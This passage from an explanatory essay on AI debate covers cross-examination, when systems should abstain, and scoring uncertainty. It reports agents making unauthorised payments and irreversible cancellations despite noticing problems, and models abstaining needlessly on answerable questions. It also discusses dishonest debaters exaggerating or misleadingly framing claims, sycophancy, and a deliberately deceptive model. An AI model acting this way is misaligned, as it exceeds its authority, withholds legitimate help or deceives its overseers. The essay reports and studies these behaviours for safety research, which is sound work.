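A question-definer rules only on the original question, but Alice's iceberg argument depends on a shift in the meaning of her own words. Cross-examination handles this by taking a statement to mean whatever its author would have said it meant right after writing it. The system saves a copy of Alice at that moment. Bob can later question the copy, which has not seen the rest of the debate and does not know which step he plans to challenge. The question and answer can each be up to 200 characters long. The exchange happens outside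 the main debate, so it uses none of the judge's time unless Bob quotes it.

Bob might ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. Barnes and colleagues consider three replies:

- Only the ice. Bob then attacks the conclusion that the water spills over, because it requires the total displacement to increase.
- The ice and the air. Bob then attacks the premise, because the air does not sink lower in the water but escapes.
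- Neither, or no answer. Bob rephrases the question and, if Alice's copy still will not answer, quotes the exchange to show that she is being evasive.

If Alice has not settled on a meaning, different copies of her may give different answers. Bob can ask perhaps ten times and show the judge two answers that conflict. In the primes example, he asks a copy to define "between 5 and 10" using the symbols <, > and =. The copy answers that it means more than 5 and at most 10. The only prime in that range is 7, so Bob challenges the claim that there are two.

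Bob chooses his line of attack by predicting what Alice's copy will say, which he should be able to do because he is a copy of the same model. Being a copy may not be enough if each debater concentrates on its own side of the argument, so Barnes also considers debaters that share activations, the numbers a neural network computes.

Cross-examination also extends what debate can achieve in theory. Suppose Alice makes a false claim about the result of an exponentially long computation that uses more memory than the judge can read. She describes the computation's state at the beginning, middle and end of some stretch, and Bob must say which half contains an error. He could do this if her descriptions were exact, but they are partial. Many exact middle states may fit her description of the beginning, and many others may fit her description of the end, while none fits both. Bob would need far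 too many questions to work out which half to challenge.

Copies of Alice saved at the start can each answer a question about any single bit of any state. If the copies answer consistently, their answers describe one complete computation. That computation must contain a wrong step, which Bob can find by repeatedly halving the disputed stretch. If they answer inconsistently, he can show the judge a contradiction. Barnes and colleagues conclude that debate could then settle problems in NEXP instead of only those in PSPACE. NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer could check in exponential time, and researchers believe it is larger than PSPACE.

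This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. A real debater may know that a long argument contains a mistake without knowing where, and asking what the argument's words mean will not help find it. Barnes and colleagues also suspect that the game has no stable best strategy, which might make training unstable. A dishonest debater wants its copies to agree with one another, but it also wants to be unpredictable to its opponent, which is another copy. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates must make the same move or lose but cannot coordinate in secret.

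### Honest debaters under cross-examination

Cross-examination can establish what a debater meant, but that does not always reveal a mistake. Suppose Alice argues that viruses are alive and Bob argues that they are not. Her copy says that being alive means having genes and evolving, while his says that it requires a metabolism. Both answers are consistent, and each debater is right by their own definition. They agree about viruses and differ only about the meaning of "alive", which would be useful for the judge to report. But the OpenAI rules tell the judge to assume that exactly one debater is trying to be helpful and make true claims. A judge who follows that instruction will try to work out which debater is being dishonest, even though neither is. The same can happen when two debaters give consistent but different accounts of what makes an immigration policy beneficial.

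The rules against evasion could also hurt an honest debater. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes cross-examination as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and making it commit to whether a proposition is true or false. On a borderline case, the accurate reply may be that the proposition is neither clearly true nor clearly false, and the judge may mistake that reply for evasion. Barnes and colleagues would not let a debater who gives this reply later use the proposition as a premise. That restriction is fair, since an honest debater who calls viruses a borderline case does not need the premise that they are alive.

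Honest copies may contradict one another as well. Suppose an honest debater's copies give the same answer to a borderline question nine times out of ten. An opponent who asks ten times will get at least one conflicting answer about 65% of the time and, under the rules, can choose which answers the judge sees. Showing the judge all ten would reduce the risk of misleading the judge.

Even when every word has a fixed meaning, debaters can choose what to emphasise. In the early OpenAI debates, dishonest debaters often broke a problem down in a misleading way and then made claims that were individually true. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a related problem in a mathematical model of debate with cross-examination. A debater reports a series of probabilities, and the judge tolerates small errors. By skewing each report slightly one way, the debater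 can reveal information about an unrelated hypothesis without hurting its chance of winning, and the total information revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The verdict there can still be correct, which limits the damage. A question without a correct answer has no such safeguard, so a debater's choice of framing might decide the outcome.

### Tests of cross-examination

There is little evidence that cross-examination works in practice. Barnes and colleagues wrote that it seemed to help and gave several examples, but they did not compare judges' accuracy with and without it. Barnes later told Filan that she thought changes to the rules had fixed the problem of ambiguity. *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (Barnes, 2020) invited people with a talent for physics and deception to try to beat trained honest debaters. Screened judges would have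 five minutes to decide the final round. The team's later work highlighted a different weakness, long arguments in which neither debater could find the error, so it provides little evidence of how much cross-examination helped.

Experiments with human debaters are difficult because nobody can save a copy of a person, so Barnes and colleagues proposed two substitutes. In the first, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can return the debate to the disputed statement. The opponent confirms what they meant, and they replay the debate from there. This depends on good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back indefinitely.

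The second substitute, which they had not tested, uses teams of two. If Bob suspects that Alice has changed her meaning, her partner answers the same question after seeing the debate only up to the original statement. Bob's partner reads both answers and guesses which one came from Alice's partner. A correct guess wins the debate for Bob's team. A reader of the proposal objected that a blind guess succeeds half the time, so any team that expects to lose has a reason to make the accusation.

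AISI notes that more recent human experiments, including the one by Michael and colleagues, left out cross-examination. It asks researchers to replicate the benefit of cross-examination and warns that the design will need care, because no experiment can fully reproduce snapshots of a person's state of mind. No replication appears to have followed. Carro and colleagues, who tested 507 people in 2026, relied on a rule that each debater keep to one line of reasoning, partly to stop debaters from "exploiting linguistic ambiguity". The rule gives opponents no way to test whether a debater is being consistent.

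Recent experiments with AI judges also leave open whether rebuttals help expose unclear wording. Elasky and colleagues found that removing the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference to judges' performance. But programs could check the answers to their code and logic tasks, so there was probably little unclear wording to expose. Kenton and colleagues caution that results on tasks with value judgements or ambiguous correctness may differ from those on the mathematics problems they used.

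AI debaters remove the main practical obstacle to cross-examination, because an experimenter can question an earlier copy of a model just by giving it the transcript up to the disputed statement. Researchers could run the same debates with and without cross-examination and compare how often judges choose the correct answer. For questions without a determinate answer, they would need a different measure, such as how often judges notice that two debaters, each consistent, mean different things by the same word.

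## When a system should decline to answer

Two honest debaters who mean different things by "alive" need a way to tell the judge so without losing. They could abstain, which means declining to answer, with or without a stated reason. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large set of tests for language models, counts any response that avoids a direct answer as an abstention, whether it admits ignorance, adds caveats or points out a problem with the question. This definition makes scoring easy, but it groups together replies that give the asker different information.

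### Four ways to decline

"I do not know" is an appropriate reply when a question has an answer but the system doesn't know it, such as what happened to the princes in the Tower. The reply leaves open the possibility that someone better informed could help.

Asking for clarification is a good response to an underspecified question. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog whose prescription is 5 milligrams per kilogram. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the system can't work out from veterinary knowledge but the owner can supply. When there are only two or three possibilities, the system can answer for each of them instead of asking.

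"No single answer is correct" is an appropriate response to questions about borderline cases, such as whether viruses are alive, and about options that cannot be ranked. But it is a claim about the question, so it can be false. A system that says it about a distant digit of pi is wrong, even if it sounds cautious, because that digit has a definite value.

A system should reply "This is not mine to decide" when someone else has the authority to decide. The traveller has to choose between Alaska and Bali herself, and voters or their representatives have to decide how much weight an immigration policy should give to refugees. The reply can also be right when the system knows the answer. An AI system that handles a company's payments may be sure that an invoice is genuine and still need a manager's approval to pay it. When a system leaves a decision to someone else, it should still set out the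 relevant facts.

A system need not decline to answer a question with a false presupposition, because it can answer by pointing out the mistake. AbstentionBench nevertheless counts replies such as "France has no king" as abstentions.

### The rule for admitting ignorance

Irving and colleagues worried that questions too hard for a debate would produce wrong answers that nobody could tell from right ones. They therefore proposed that the judge reward a debater who admits ignorance. The debater would have to argue successfully that the ignorance is justified, because otherwise "I do not know" would be a safe reply to every question.

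A two-player game illustrates the rule. Max wants a high final score, and Min wants a low one. The players debate whether the score under best play is at most 4. They may show the judge only two moves, one each, although some lines of play last three moves.

In one version, Min can end the game at 4 or 2, depending on Max's opening move. This proves that the score is at most 4, whatever happens in the longer lines, so a claim of ignorance would fail. In another version, the score under best play is 5. After Max's opening move, Min can either end the game at 10, which does not help Min, or let it continue to a third move, which is past the limit. Max cannot prove that the score is above 4 without the third move, but has proved that two moves are too few to tell.

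The same idea works for longer games. Alice can claim that a game will last too long for a 100-move debate to settle. She then plays to delay the end while Bob tries to win quickly. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her claim, and otherwise she has justified it.

Each of these games has a definite result under best play, which a longer debate could reveal. They therefore show how a debater can justify "I do not know", but not how it can justify "no single answer is correct". Irving and colleagues apply the same rule to the holiday question, in which Alice argues that nobody can answer with confidence because Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. If she is right, a longer debate would not settle the question.

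To defeat Alice, Bob has to find an advantage of Bali that Alaska does not offset with one the judge considers incomparable. If Bob says that Bali is warmer, Alice can reply that Alaska has wilderness. The traveller cannot weigh warmth against wilderness, so Bob's attempt fails. If he then shows that part of Bali is wild enough for this traveller, Alaska's wilderness no longer offsets Bali's warmth, and Alice loses unless she can name another advantage of Alaska.

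This is a reasonable test because Bob can pick the advantage that Alice will find hardest to answer. But it checks only half of her claim, that Bali is not better than Alaska. She is also claiming that Alaska is not better than Bali, and Bob has no reason to challenge that while he is defending Bali. The test also relies on a judge who is willing to make comparisons. A judge who finds everything incomparable would accept Alaska's salmon as an answer to a saving of $2,000.

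Irving and colleagues concede that the rule for admitting ignorance has to strike a balance, and that its users could detect only some failures. Everyone would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance on most questions, because debate would become useless. But if Alice answered confidently when she should have admitted ignorance, and Bob could not win by pointing this out, the result would look like an ordinary win for Alice.

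Excessive abstention is easiest to detect when someone knows the answers. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests models on changes in land over four decades of satellite images and lets them reply "insufficient evidence" to any question. On recognition questions that had an answer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave that reply in 38.8% of its attempts, mostly without looking at an image. It declined 25 of those questions on all three attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of the 25 correctly every time. A similar test of whether models answer when they should abstain would need questions that people have already established to be indeterminate.

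### What abstaining pays

Suppose a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −c and an abstention 0. A system with credence p in its best answer can expect this score from giving it:

p − c(1 − p)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and declining scores 0. If the system's credence in its answer is p, its expected score from answering is p − c(1 − p), which is above zero only if p > c/(1 + c). With c = 1, the system should answer if its credence is above 50%. With c = 3 the threshold is 75%, and with c = 9 it is 90%. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the system should always answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, argues that grading without such a penalty rewards models and the companies training them for attempting every question.

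A model may not follow a threshold stated in its instructions. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) gave open models scoring rules with different thresholds. When the instructions included a line naming the reply to use for abstaining, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. The rate was already 93% and had little room to rise, but it did not rise with the threshold when the line was absent either. Adding the line raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. Abstention in these models depended on the format of the instructions and little on the payoffs.

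Training can build the payoffs in. *TIAR* (2026) points out that rewards of +1, −1 and 0 fix the threshold at 50% for every question. Its method has a model try each training question eight times and calculates p̂, the share of its attempted answers that were right. It then adjusts the training signal for abstaining by:

1 − 2p̂

If a quarter of the answers were right, the adjustment is +0.5, which encourages the model to abstain. If all were right, it is −1.

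The method makes sense for factual questions, and every question in the training set had a known answer. But if it were applied to "Are viruses alive?" with "no" as the gold label, it would train the model to give the wrong kind of answer. A model that always said "no" would have p̂ = 1, so if the grader classed calling viruses a borderline case as an abstention, that response would receive the largest penalty.

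Raising c does not solve this problem, because the score depends on whether an answer matches the label. A system that is 95% sure the label is "no" gets a better expected score by answering "no" than by declining, even when c = 9 and it is certain the case is borderline. A better scheme would treat "no single answer is correct" as an answer, worth +1 if the question is indeterminate and −c if it is not. The score of 0 would then apply only to "I do not know".

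A request for clarification needs its own score, since it leads to an answer but takes the asker's time. Suppose 70% of people who ask whether an eighty-year-old woman has children mean offspring and 30% mean young people. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses c, answering for the likelier meaning earns 0.7 − 0.3c on average. Requesting clarification and then answering correctly earns 1 − k, where k is the penalty for the delay. Requesting clarification is therefore better when k < 0.3(1 + c), or k < 0.6 if c = 1.

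Suppose a debater scores 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 1/2 for a draw. Any debater with less than an even chance of winning prefers a draw, whatever the truth, and its opponent prefers to continue. If either side could declare a draw, the weaker one always would. If both had to agree, they would do so only when evenly matched. The judge therefore has to decide whether the question should end in a draw.

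A draw may still be too small a reward for arguing that no single answer is correct. Suppose Alice has a 40% chance of winning with "viruses are alive" and a 70% chance of convincing the judge that no single answer is correct. If success earns a draw and failure loses the debate, the more accurate reply is worth only 0.7 × 1/2 = 0.35, less than the 0.4 she can expect from insisting that viruses are alive. If success earns a full win, the more accurate reply is worth 0.7. Bob may also conclude that no single answer is correct. The rules let both debaters defend the same answer, so the judge can then reward whichever of them explains it better.

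Awarding a full win for the claim that a question is indeterminate gives debaters more reason to make that claim when they know it is false. Whether this matters depends on how easily they can fool the judge about indeterminacy.

### Arguing about whether the question is ambiguous

A critic can object that, under this rule, the judge would be as open to manipulation about whether a question is ambiguous as about its answer. The traveller might endorse either destination after hearing a good case for it, so Alice would advertise Alaska's wilderness and Bob would advertise Bali's temples. If Alice expected to lose, she would start to argue that the question was ambiguous, and Bob would argue that it was not. Both would have plenty of material, because most questions are a little ambiguous and few are hopelessly so.

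Narrowing the debate to a checkable fact does not necessarily settle the original question. Suppose the debaters disagree about whether an animal that has a cat's genes but looks and behaves like a dog is a cat. They might end up arguing over what the owner wrote under its photograph. The judge could check the caption letter by letter, but this would settle whether the animal is a cat only if the judge had already accepted that the owner's word decides what counts as one.

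One option is to let a debater answer that the traveller could be persuaded of either destination. She could test this by listening to both cases, but if she heard the case for Alaska first and it convinced her, she might no longer believe that the case for Bali could have convinced her too. An AI judge avoids this problem because its developers can run a fresh copy for each case. Another system could also forecast which case would win in each order and build up a record of accuracy. But if the judge could be persuaded of either answer, that would show only that it is easy to persuade, not that the question lacks a correct answer. Someone weak at arithmetic might accept a clever argument that 91 is prime and, on another day, a sound argument that it is not.

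Another reply is that fewer questions are open than people think. Someone who has never heard of integration might claim that a curved shape has no exact area, and a debater could refute them by explaining integration. Perhaps an AI system could likewise show that a question about holidays has an answer by explaining a theory of what makes them enjoyable. This is a good reason to let debaters challenge a claim that a question has no determinate answer, but it does not help with questions for which no such theory exists. Regularly letting AI debaters explain to a judge how to think about a question also gives them a great deal of influence over the answer.

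The objection is less convincing if the judge requires debaters to justify a claim that a question is ambiguous. A debater who says a question has several readings should state at least two, show that they have different answers, and explain why the asker might have meant either. Suppose the question is whether water boils at 100°C, and Alice, who is losing, points out that it boils at a lower temperature up a mountain. This is true, but if the asker is cooking at sea level, the difference doesn't matter and her claim of ambiguity should fail. If a debater instead claims that two holidays cannot be ranked, the judge can ask the traveller whether a free extra night would settle her choice.

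Such checks make false claims of ambiguity harder to defend, but they do not remove the problem. Some questions may be borderline cases of being vague enough to matter, and on those the debaters would again be competing to influence a judge who has nothing definite to check.

### Whether AI judges and models abstain

All of this requires a judge willing to call a question open. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, gave AI judges that option in a wargame, where no list of correct answers exists. Four models (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6) each rated the difficulty of 378 player actions, and a die roll then decided whether each action succeeded. The judges also reported their confidence in each ruling, with anything below 0.4 counted as "not sure". None of the 1,511 rulings fell below 0.4, and confidence averaged 0.76, with a low of 0.56.

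The rulings were less stable than this confidence suggests. Epstein had Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each judging alone, rule again on the same actions with the same die rolls. About 16% of outcomes changed for Opus 5 and 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Disagreement within the panel did not help identify fragile rulings, since its correlation with whether the panel's outcome differed from the one under the game's fixed rules was only 0.02.

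The AI judges never abstained, but that is not clearly a fault. A judge who doubted that an action would work could give it even odds and be confident in that estimate. Epstein's result shows that offering a "not sure" option is not enough to make AI judges use it, but without human judges for comparison, it doesn't show how often they should have used it.

AbstentionBench is a more direct test because each question is labelled with whether a model should abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues built it from 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, and tested 20 models. The models generally recognised questions whose answers nobody knows, but often gave definite answers to questions that lacked necessary information, rested on a false premise or depended on personal opinion. Larger models did hardly better than smaller ones.

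Kirichenko and colleagues found that extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse on average at abstaining, even in mathematics and science. When a question lacked necessary information, the reasoning models often invented it, sometimes after writing that they were uncertain. The researchers suspect that rewarding models for checkable answers teaches them to give definite ones. A prompt describing when to abstain helped without causing many needless abstentions.

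Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. *TIAR* reports results for newer models, using one dataset for each reason to abstain. The table shows how often each model abstained when it should have.

| Reason to abstain | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | 100% | 95.7% | 82.6% |
| The asker's intent is unclear | 100% | 84.3% | 96.1% |
| Necessary information is missing | 62.3% | 67.9% | 62.3% |
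| The question has a false premise | 55.6% | 59.3% | 66.7% |
| The question is subjective | 85.7% | 92.9% | 100% |

The models still missed about a third or more of the problems with missing information or a false premise. They scored much higher on subjective questions, at 92.9% and 85.7%, but the samples were probably small, since 13 and 12 right answers out of 14 would give those percentages. "I don't know" also earns the same mark as an explanation of why the question has no single answer, so the scores don't show whether the models gave the right kind of reply.

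More recent models still have this problem, and their results depend heavily on how researchers ask. In *Jev in Medicine* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol answered 94.6% of answerable medical questions correctly but chose "I don't know or cannot answer" for only 8.6% of the questions where that was the right choice. The researchers had not warned it that some questions were unanswerable. Such warnings raised the rate for an older model, GPT-4o, from 3.7% to around half.

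*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) removed the data that some scientific questions relied on. Claude Opus 5.5 still gave the originally correct answer 85% of the time. When the researchers added an option saying that the data were insufficient, the model chose it 59% of the time when the data were missing and never when they were present.

A model that abstains often is not necessarily good at recognising when it should. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with an option to abstain. When the correct answer was among the options, abstention ranged from 0% to 63%. When the researchers replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average. Abstention therefore depended much more on each model's general readiness to abstain than on whether a correct option was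 available.

### Noticing a problem and acting on it

Some models detect that a question is unanswerable and answer it anyway. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared people with small and medium-sized open models. Many of the questions were school mathematics problems missing a necessary quantity. People abstained more accurately than every reasoning model tested and took about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

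The models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning and then kept going. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained several of them with a reward that discouraged further reasoning once a model had worked out whether anything was missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models could internally recognise a problem as unsolvable without saying so.

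The gap is more serious when a system should decline because the decision isn't its to make. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, in simulated situations where they should have stopped. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised transfers of $500 after acknowledging that a required verifier was missing. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. A debater who mentions a problem late can still lose the debate, but an agent may already have done something it can't undo.

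During training, rewarding a model for reporting that a question is underspecified may be enough if the model can already detect the problem. Otherwise the reward has nothing to reinforce, and an opponent or a judge will have to point out the problem.

### Guessing about facts

The best-known measurements of abstention concern facts. Artificial Analysis uses its AA-Omniscience test to measure what it calls a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, including those it declines. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 18 wrong and declines 12, its rate is 18 out of 30, or 60%, although only 18% of all its replies are wrong. A very knowledgeable model can therefore have a high rate.

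The rate varies widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis also lists rates of 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Its net score for the test adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and ignores abstentions, which corresponds to c = 1.

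These figures show little about how models handle indeterminate questions, because the test is designed to exclude such questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* describes an automated process meant to write unambiguous questions. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the test in October, it revised questions that had turned out ambiguous or wrong.

A model that guesses a date has too little information and answers anyway. Better knowledge or a larger penalty for wrong answers would help, provided, in the case of the penalty, that the model's credence is low when it is likely to be wrong. A model that says viruses are not alive may have all the relevant information and high credence in its answer, because the textbooks it learned from gave the same answer. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) describes a failure to abstain as answering a different question from the one the user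 asked. On that view, the model has correctly answered whether viruses have a metabolism, and its confidence in that answer is justified.

The two faults can therefore occur separately. A model that almost never guesses may tell the organiser of a children's party that the eighty-year-old woman has a child, without noticing the other meaning of "child", and a model that invents dates may still explain borderline cases well. To measure how well a model handles indeterminate questions, researchers could pair each one with a determinate question on the same subject, such as whether viruses are alive and whether they can reproduce outside a host cell. A model would score well only if it called the first question borderline and answered "no" to the second, so a model that always hedged or always gave a definite answer would fail.

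## Reporting uncertainty, and debating how people would judge

A system can attach a percentage to an answer, such as "70% yes", instead of declining to answer or committing fully. That figure may be a credence, the probability that "yes" is correct, or an annotator share, the fraction of a stated group of annotators who would say yes. The two are easy to confuse, and a debate that rewards one will not necessarily produce the other.

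### Two meanings of 50%

Five of the ten digits are even, and nobody can calculate the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of pi, so the reasonable credence that it is even is 50%. This credence reflects ignorance, and it would move to 0% or 100% if someone found the digit.

Nie and colleagues' 100 annotators divided evenly on whether gliding under a huge parachute implies "falling to safety". Here 50% describes how the annotators split, and a system can be almost certain of that split.

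The two numbers can also be far apart. A system that can factor 91 should have a credence of almost 0% that 91 is prime, even if it expects 40% of hurried annotators to call it prime. A system might be 95% confident that there is no single correct answer to whether viruses are alive, and still predict that biologists would split evenly between yes and no.

A system can also be unsure what share of annotators would say yes. Suppose it expects every annotator to give the same answer but can't predict which. Its best prediction for one random annotator is 50% yes, the same as if it expected an even split. But after seeing one "yes", it should be sure that the next annotator will say yes too, whereas under an even split the prediction stays at 50%. Reporting a range avoids this confusion, because the system would report "between 45% and 55% would say yes" for the even split and "nearly everyone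 or nearly no one would" for the other case.

### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Debaters in OpenAI's 2020 experiments sometimes had to state probabilities, which caused trouble under a rule that the better answer wins. Suppose a claim has a 98% probability of being true, and an honest debater says 98% while the opponent says 99.99%. Whenever the claim turns out to be true, which happens 98% of the time, the judge prefers the opponent because 99.99% looks like the better answer. Debaters who train to win as often as possible will therefore learn to exaggerate.

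The remedy was to score the probabilities themselves. Under the logarithmic rule, a debater who gives a claim probability q scores ln q if the claim is true and ln(1 − q) if it is false. The scores are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Stated probability | Score if true (98% of cases) | Score if false (2% of cases) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | −0.020 | −3.912 | −0.098 |
| 99.99% | −0.0001 | −9.210 | −0.184 |

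The exaggerator gains about 0.02 nats on 98 questions out of 100 and loses 5.3 nats on each of the other two, an average loss of 0.086 nats per question.

A scoring rule is proper if people get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. For someone whose credence is p, the expected score under the logarithmic rule is:

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The expected score has slope p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p, so any other report lowers it. Michael and colleagues paid their judges using a rule that works the same way, with logarithms to base 2. This result depends on debaters maximising their average score. If the trainer instead declares the debater with the higher score the winner, the exaggerator again wins 98% of the time.

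Separate probabilities can mislead a judge when claims are connected. Suppose an argument rests on claims A and B, and the honest debater knows that one of them is false but not which. The debater can honestly give each a probability of 50%, but a judge who multiplies the two will conclude that there is a 25% chance both are true, when the debater knows they can't both be. OpenAI's researchers therefore had debaters condition each answer on the earlier ones. The honest debater can then say that A is 50% likely, and that B is 0% likely if A is true.

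Every scoring rule compares a forecast with an outcome, so a system learns to predict whichever outcome the trainer uses. Suppose 60% of annotators would call a comment offensive. A system scored against the label of one random annotator does best by reporting 60%, while a system scored against the majority label of a large group does best by reporting nearly 100%. Both forecasts are accurate, but neither is a credence that the comment really is offensive.

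### Calibration when annotators disagree

The same choice affects how researchers test whether a system's confidence is justified. A system is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers in which it has 80% confidence are correct. The usual test sorts answers into groups by confidence, compares the average confidence in each group with the share that were correct, and averages the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error:

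ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in group m and N is the total.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, showed that this test penalises a perfect forecaster of annotators. They imagined a system that assigns each option the exact share of annotators who chose it. Its top option always matches the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is lower wherever annotators disagree, and the test counts the difference as error. On part of ChaosNLI, the dataset with 100 labels per item, this system had an ECE of 0.25, which means that the largest share averaged 75%. RoBERTa, an ordinary trained classifier, scored better, at 0.14.

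To lower its error on this test, the perfect forecaster would have to misreport how divided people are. Baan and colleagues propose comparing each prediction directly with the annotators' answers. One of their measures compares how undecided the system and the annotators are, and another checks whether both rank the options in the same order. The strictest is the total variation distance between the two sets of shares:

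distance = ½ Σ_k |f_k − π_k|

In this formula, f_k is the probability the system gives option k, and π_k is the share of annotators who chose it. If a system gives "falling to safety" a probability of 90% and the annotators split evenly, the distance is 0.4.

Whether an improvement looked worthwhile depended on the measure. Temperature scaling is a standard adjustment that makes a classifier's probabilities more or less extreme without changing which answer it ranks highest. It nearly solved the problem by the usual measure, cutting RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but it reduced the average distance from the annotators' shares only from 0.26 to 0.22. The adjusted classifier made fewer very bad predictions, but also fewer nearly perfect ones.

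The distance measure needs many annotators per item. With only one, it equals 1 minus the probability the system gave to that person's label. Suppose annotators would split 60–40. A system that reports 60–40 has an expected distance of 0.48 from one random label, while a system that reports 100% for the majority option has an expected distance of 0.40, so exaggerating again improves the score. The logarithmic rule does not have this defect, which makes it safer when there are few labels.

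The paper's title is also too sweeping as advice, because Baan and colleagues' argument applies only where people's judgments are the only available standard. When annotators disagree about whether 91 is prime, there is still a correct answer, so it still makes sense to check whether a system's confidence matches how often it is right.

### Bayesian truth serum

Scoring a forecast against a poll assumes that people answer honestly, but nobody can check their answers to a question that has no correct one. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a way to reward people for honesty without checking their answers. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. MIT's project page *bayesian truth serum* lists applications to artistic judgements, chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasting.

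The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. In its usual form, someone who gives answer k scores:

ln(x̄_k / ȳ_k) + Σ_j x̄_j ln(y_j / x̄_j)

The share of respondents who gave answer k is x̄_k, and ȳ_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The respondent's own prediction for answer j is y_j. The first term rewards an answer that is more common than respondents predicted. The second term is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

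Honesty is the better strategy because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Suppose everyone starts out believing it equally likely that 80% or 20% of people would call viruses alive. Someone inclined to call them alive now gives the 80% case a probability of 80%, and so predicts that 68% of people will say "alive", while someone inclined the other way predicts 32%.

If the true share is 80%, the geometric mean of the predictions for "alive" is only 58%. The answer is therefore surprisingly common and earns ln(0.80/0.58), or about 0.31, while "not alive" earns −0.62. If the true share is 20%, the two scores swap. A person who thinks viruses are alive does not know which case holds but gives the first an 80% probability. On average, answering honestly earns that person 0.13 and lying earns −0.43, and the scoring does not require anyone to decide whether viruses are alive.

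This result depends on strong assumptions. Respondents must share the same beliefs before they consider their own opinions, and must update those beliefs correctly. There must be many respondents, and the calculation assumes that the others are honest. A respondent's opinion must also carry information about other people's. If everyone already knows that 30% of people will say "alive", the prediction matches the result, the first term is zero for both answers, and lying doesn't lower the respondent's score. The assumption of shared starting beliefs is doubtful on the questions that divide groups. A Dutch annotator who knows that Americans use "Cheesehead" fondly has little reason to treat their own reaction as evidence about Americans.

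Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the method to train a small language model not to give in to users. They showed the model a true-or-false question along with a user's opinion and sampled 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction. They treated each response as a separate respondent, so training required no correct answers. When shown the user's opinion, the model changed its answer on 23% of test questions before training and 4% after. Its accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Without the prediction term, the improvement disappeared.

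The experiment used factual questions, and Mytsyk and colleagues state that the reward concerns the model's own belief, not the truth. If all 64 responses confidently agree on a falsehood, every response scores zero and the model learns nothing. If every response in a group reported the opposite of its belief, the group would score as well as an honest one. The researchers also prompted the model to predict what percentage of people would say "true", but the reward compared that prediction with the model's own 64 responses. On a question that divides people, the share of people who say "true" could be very different from the share of responses that do.

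A related method does not ask for predictions. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, reward a model's answer if reading it helps a third model, the "expert", to predict what another model answered:

score = ln Pr(other answer | this answer) − ln Pr(other answer)

If the expert's probability for the other model's answer rises from 40% to 60%, the score is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The idea is that a well-informed answer helps predict both others' right answers and their likely mistakes. The researchers used a 135-million-parameter expert to retrain an 8-billion-parameter model that malicious training had made deceptive, and the model regained most of its lost truthfulness.

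The basic guarantee again requires everyone to share prior beliefs. Qiu and colleagues call this unrealistic and prove a weaker version for models whose priors differ by a limited amount. In that version, honesty is approximately the best strategy if the pools of models and experts are large and represent the same population. The looser assumption is useful for contested questions, but their training results measure accuracy against known answers, so they do not show how the method treats two honest models that understand "alive" differently.

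### A debate about what people would say

Debate can directly use the share of annotators who give each answer. Most theoretical work assumes that human judgement always gives the same yes-or-no answer to the same question. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) instead models human judgement as random, so a question might get a "yes" three times out of four. The debaters then argue about that probability.

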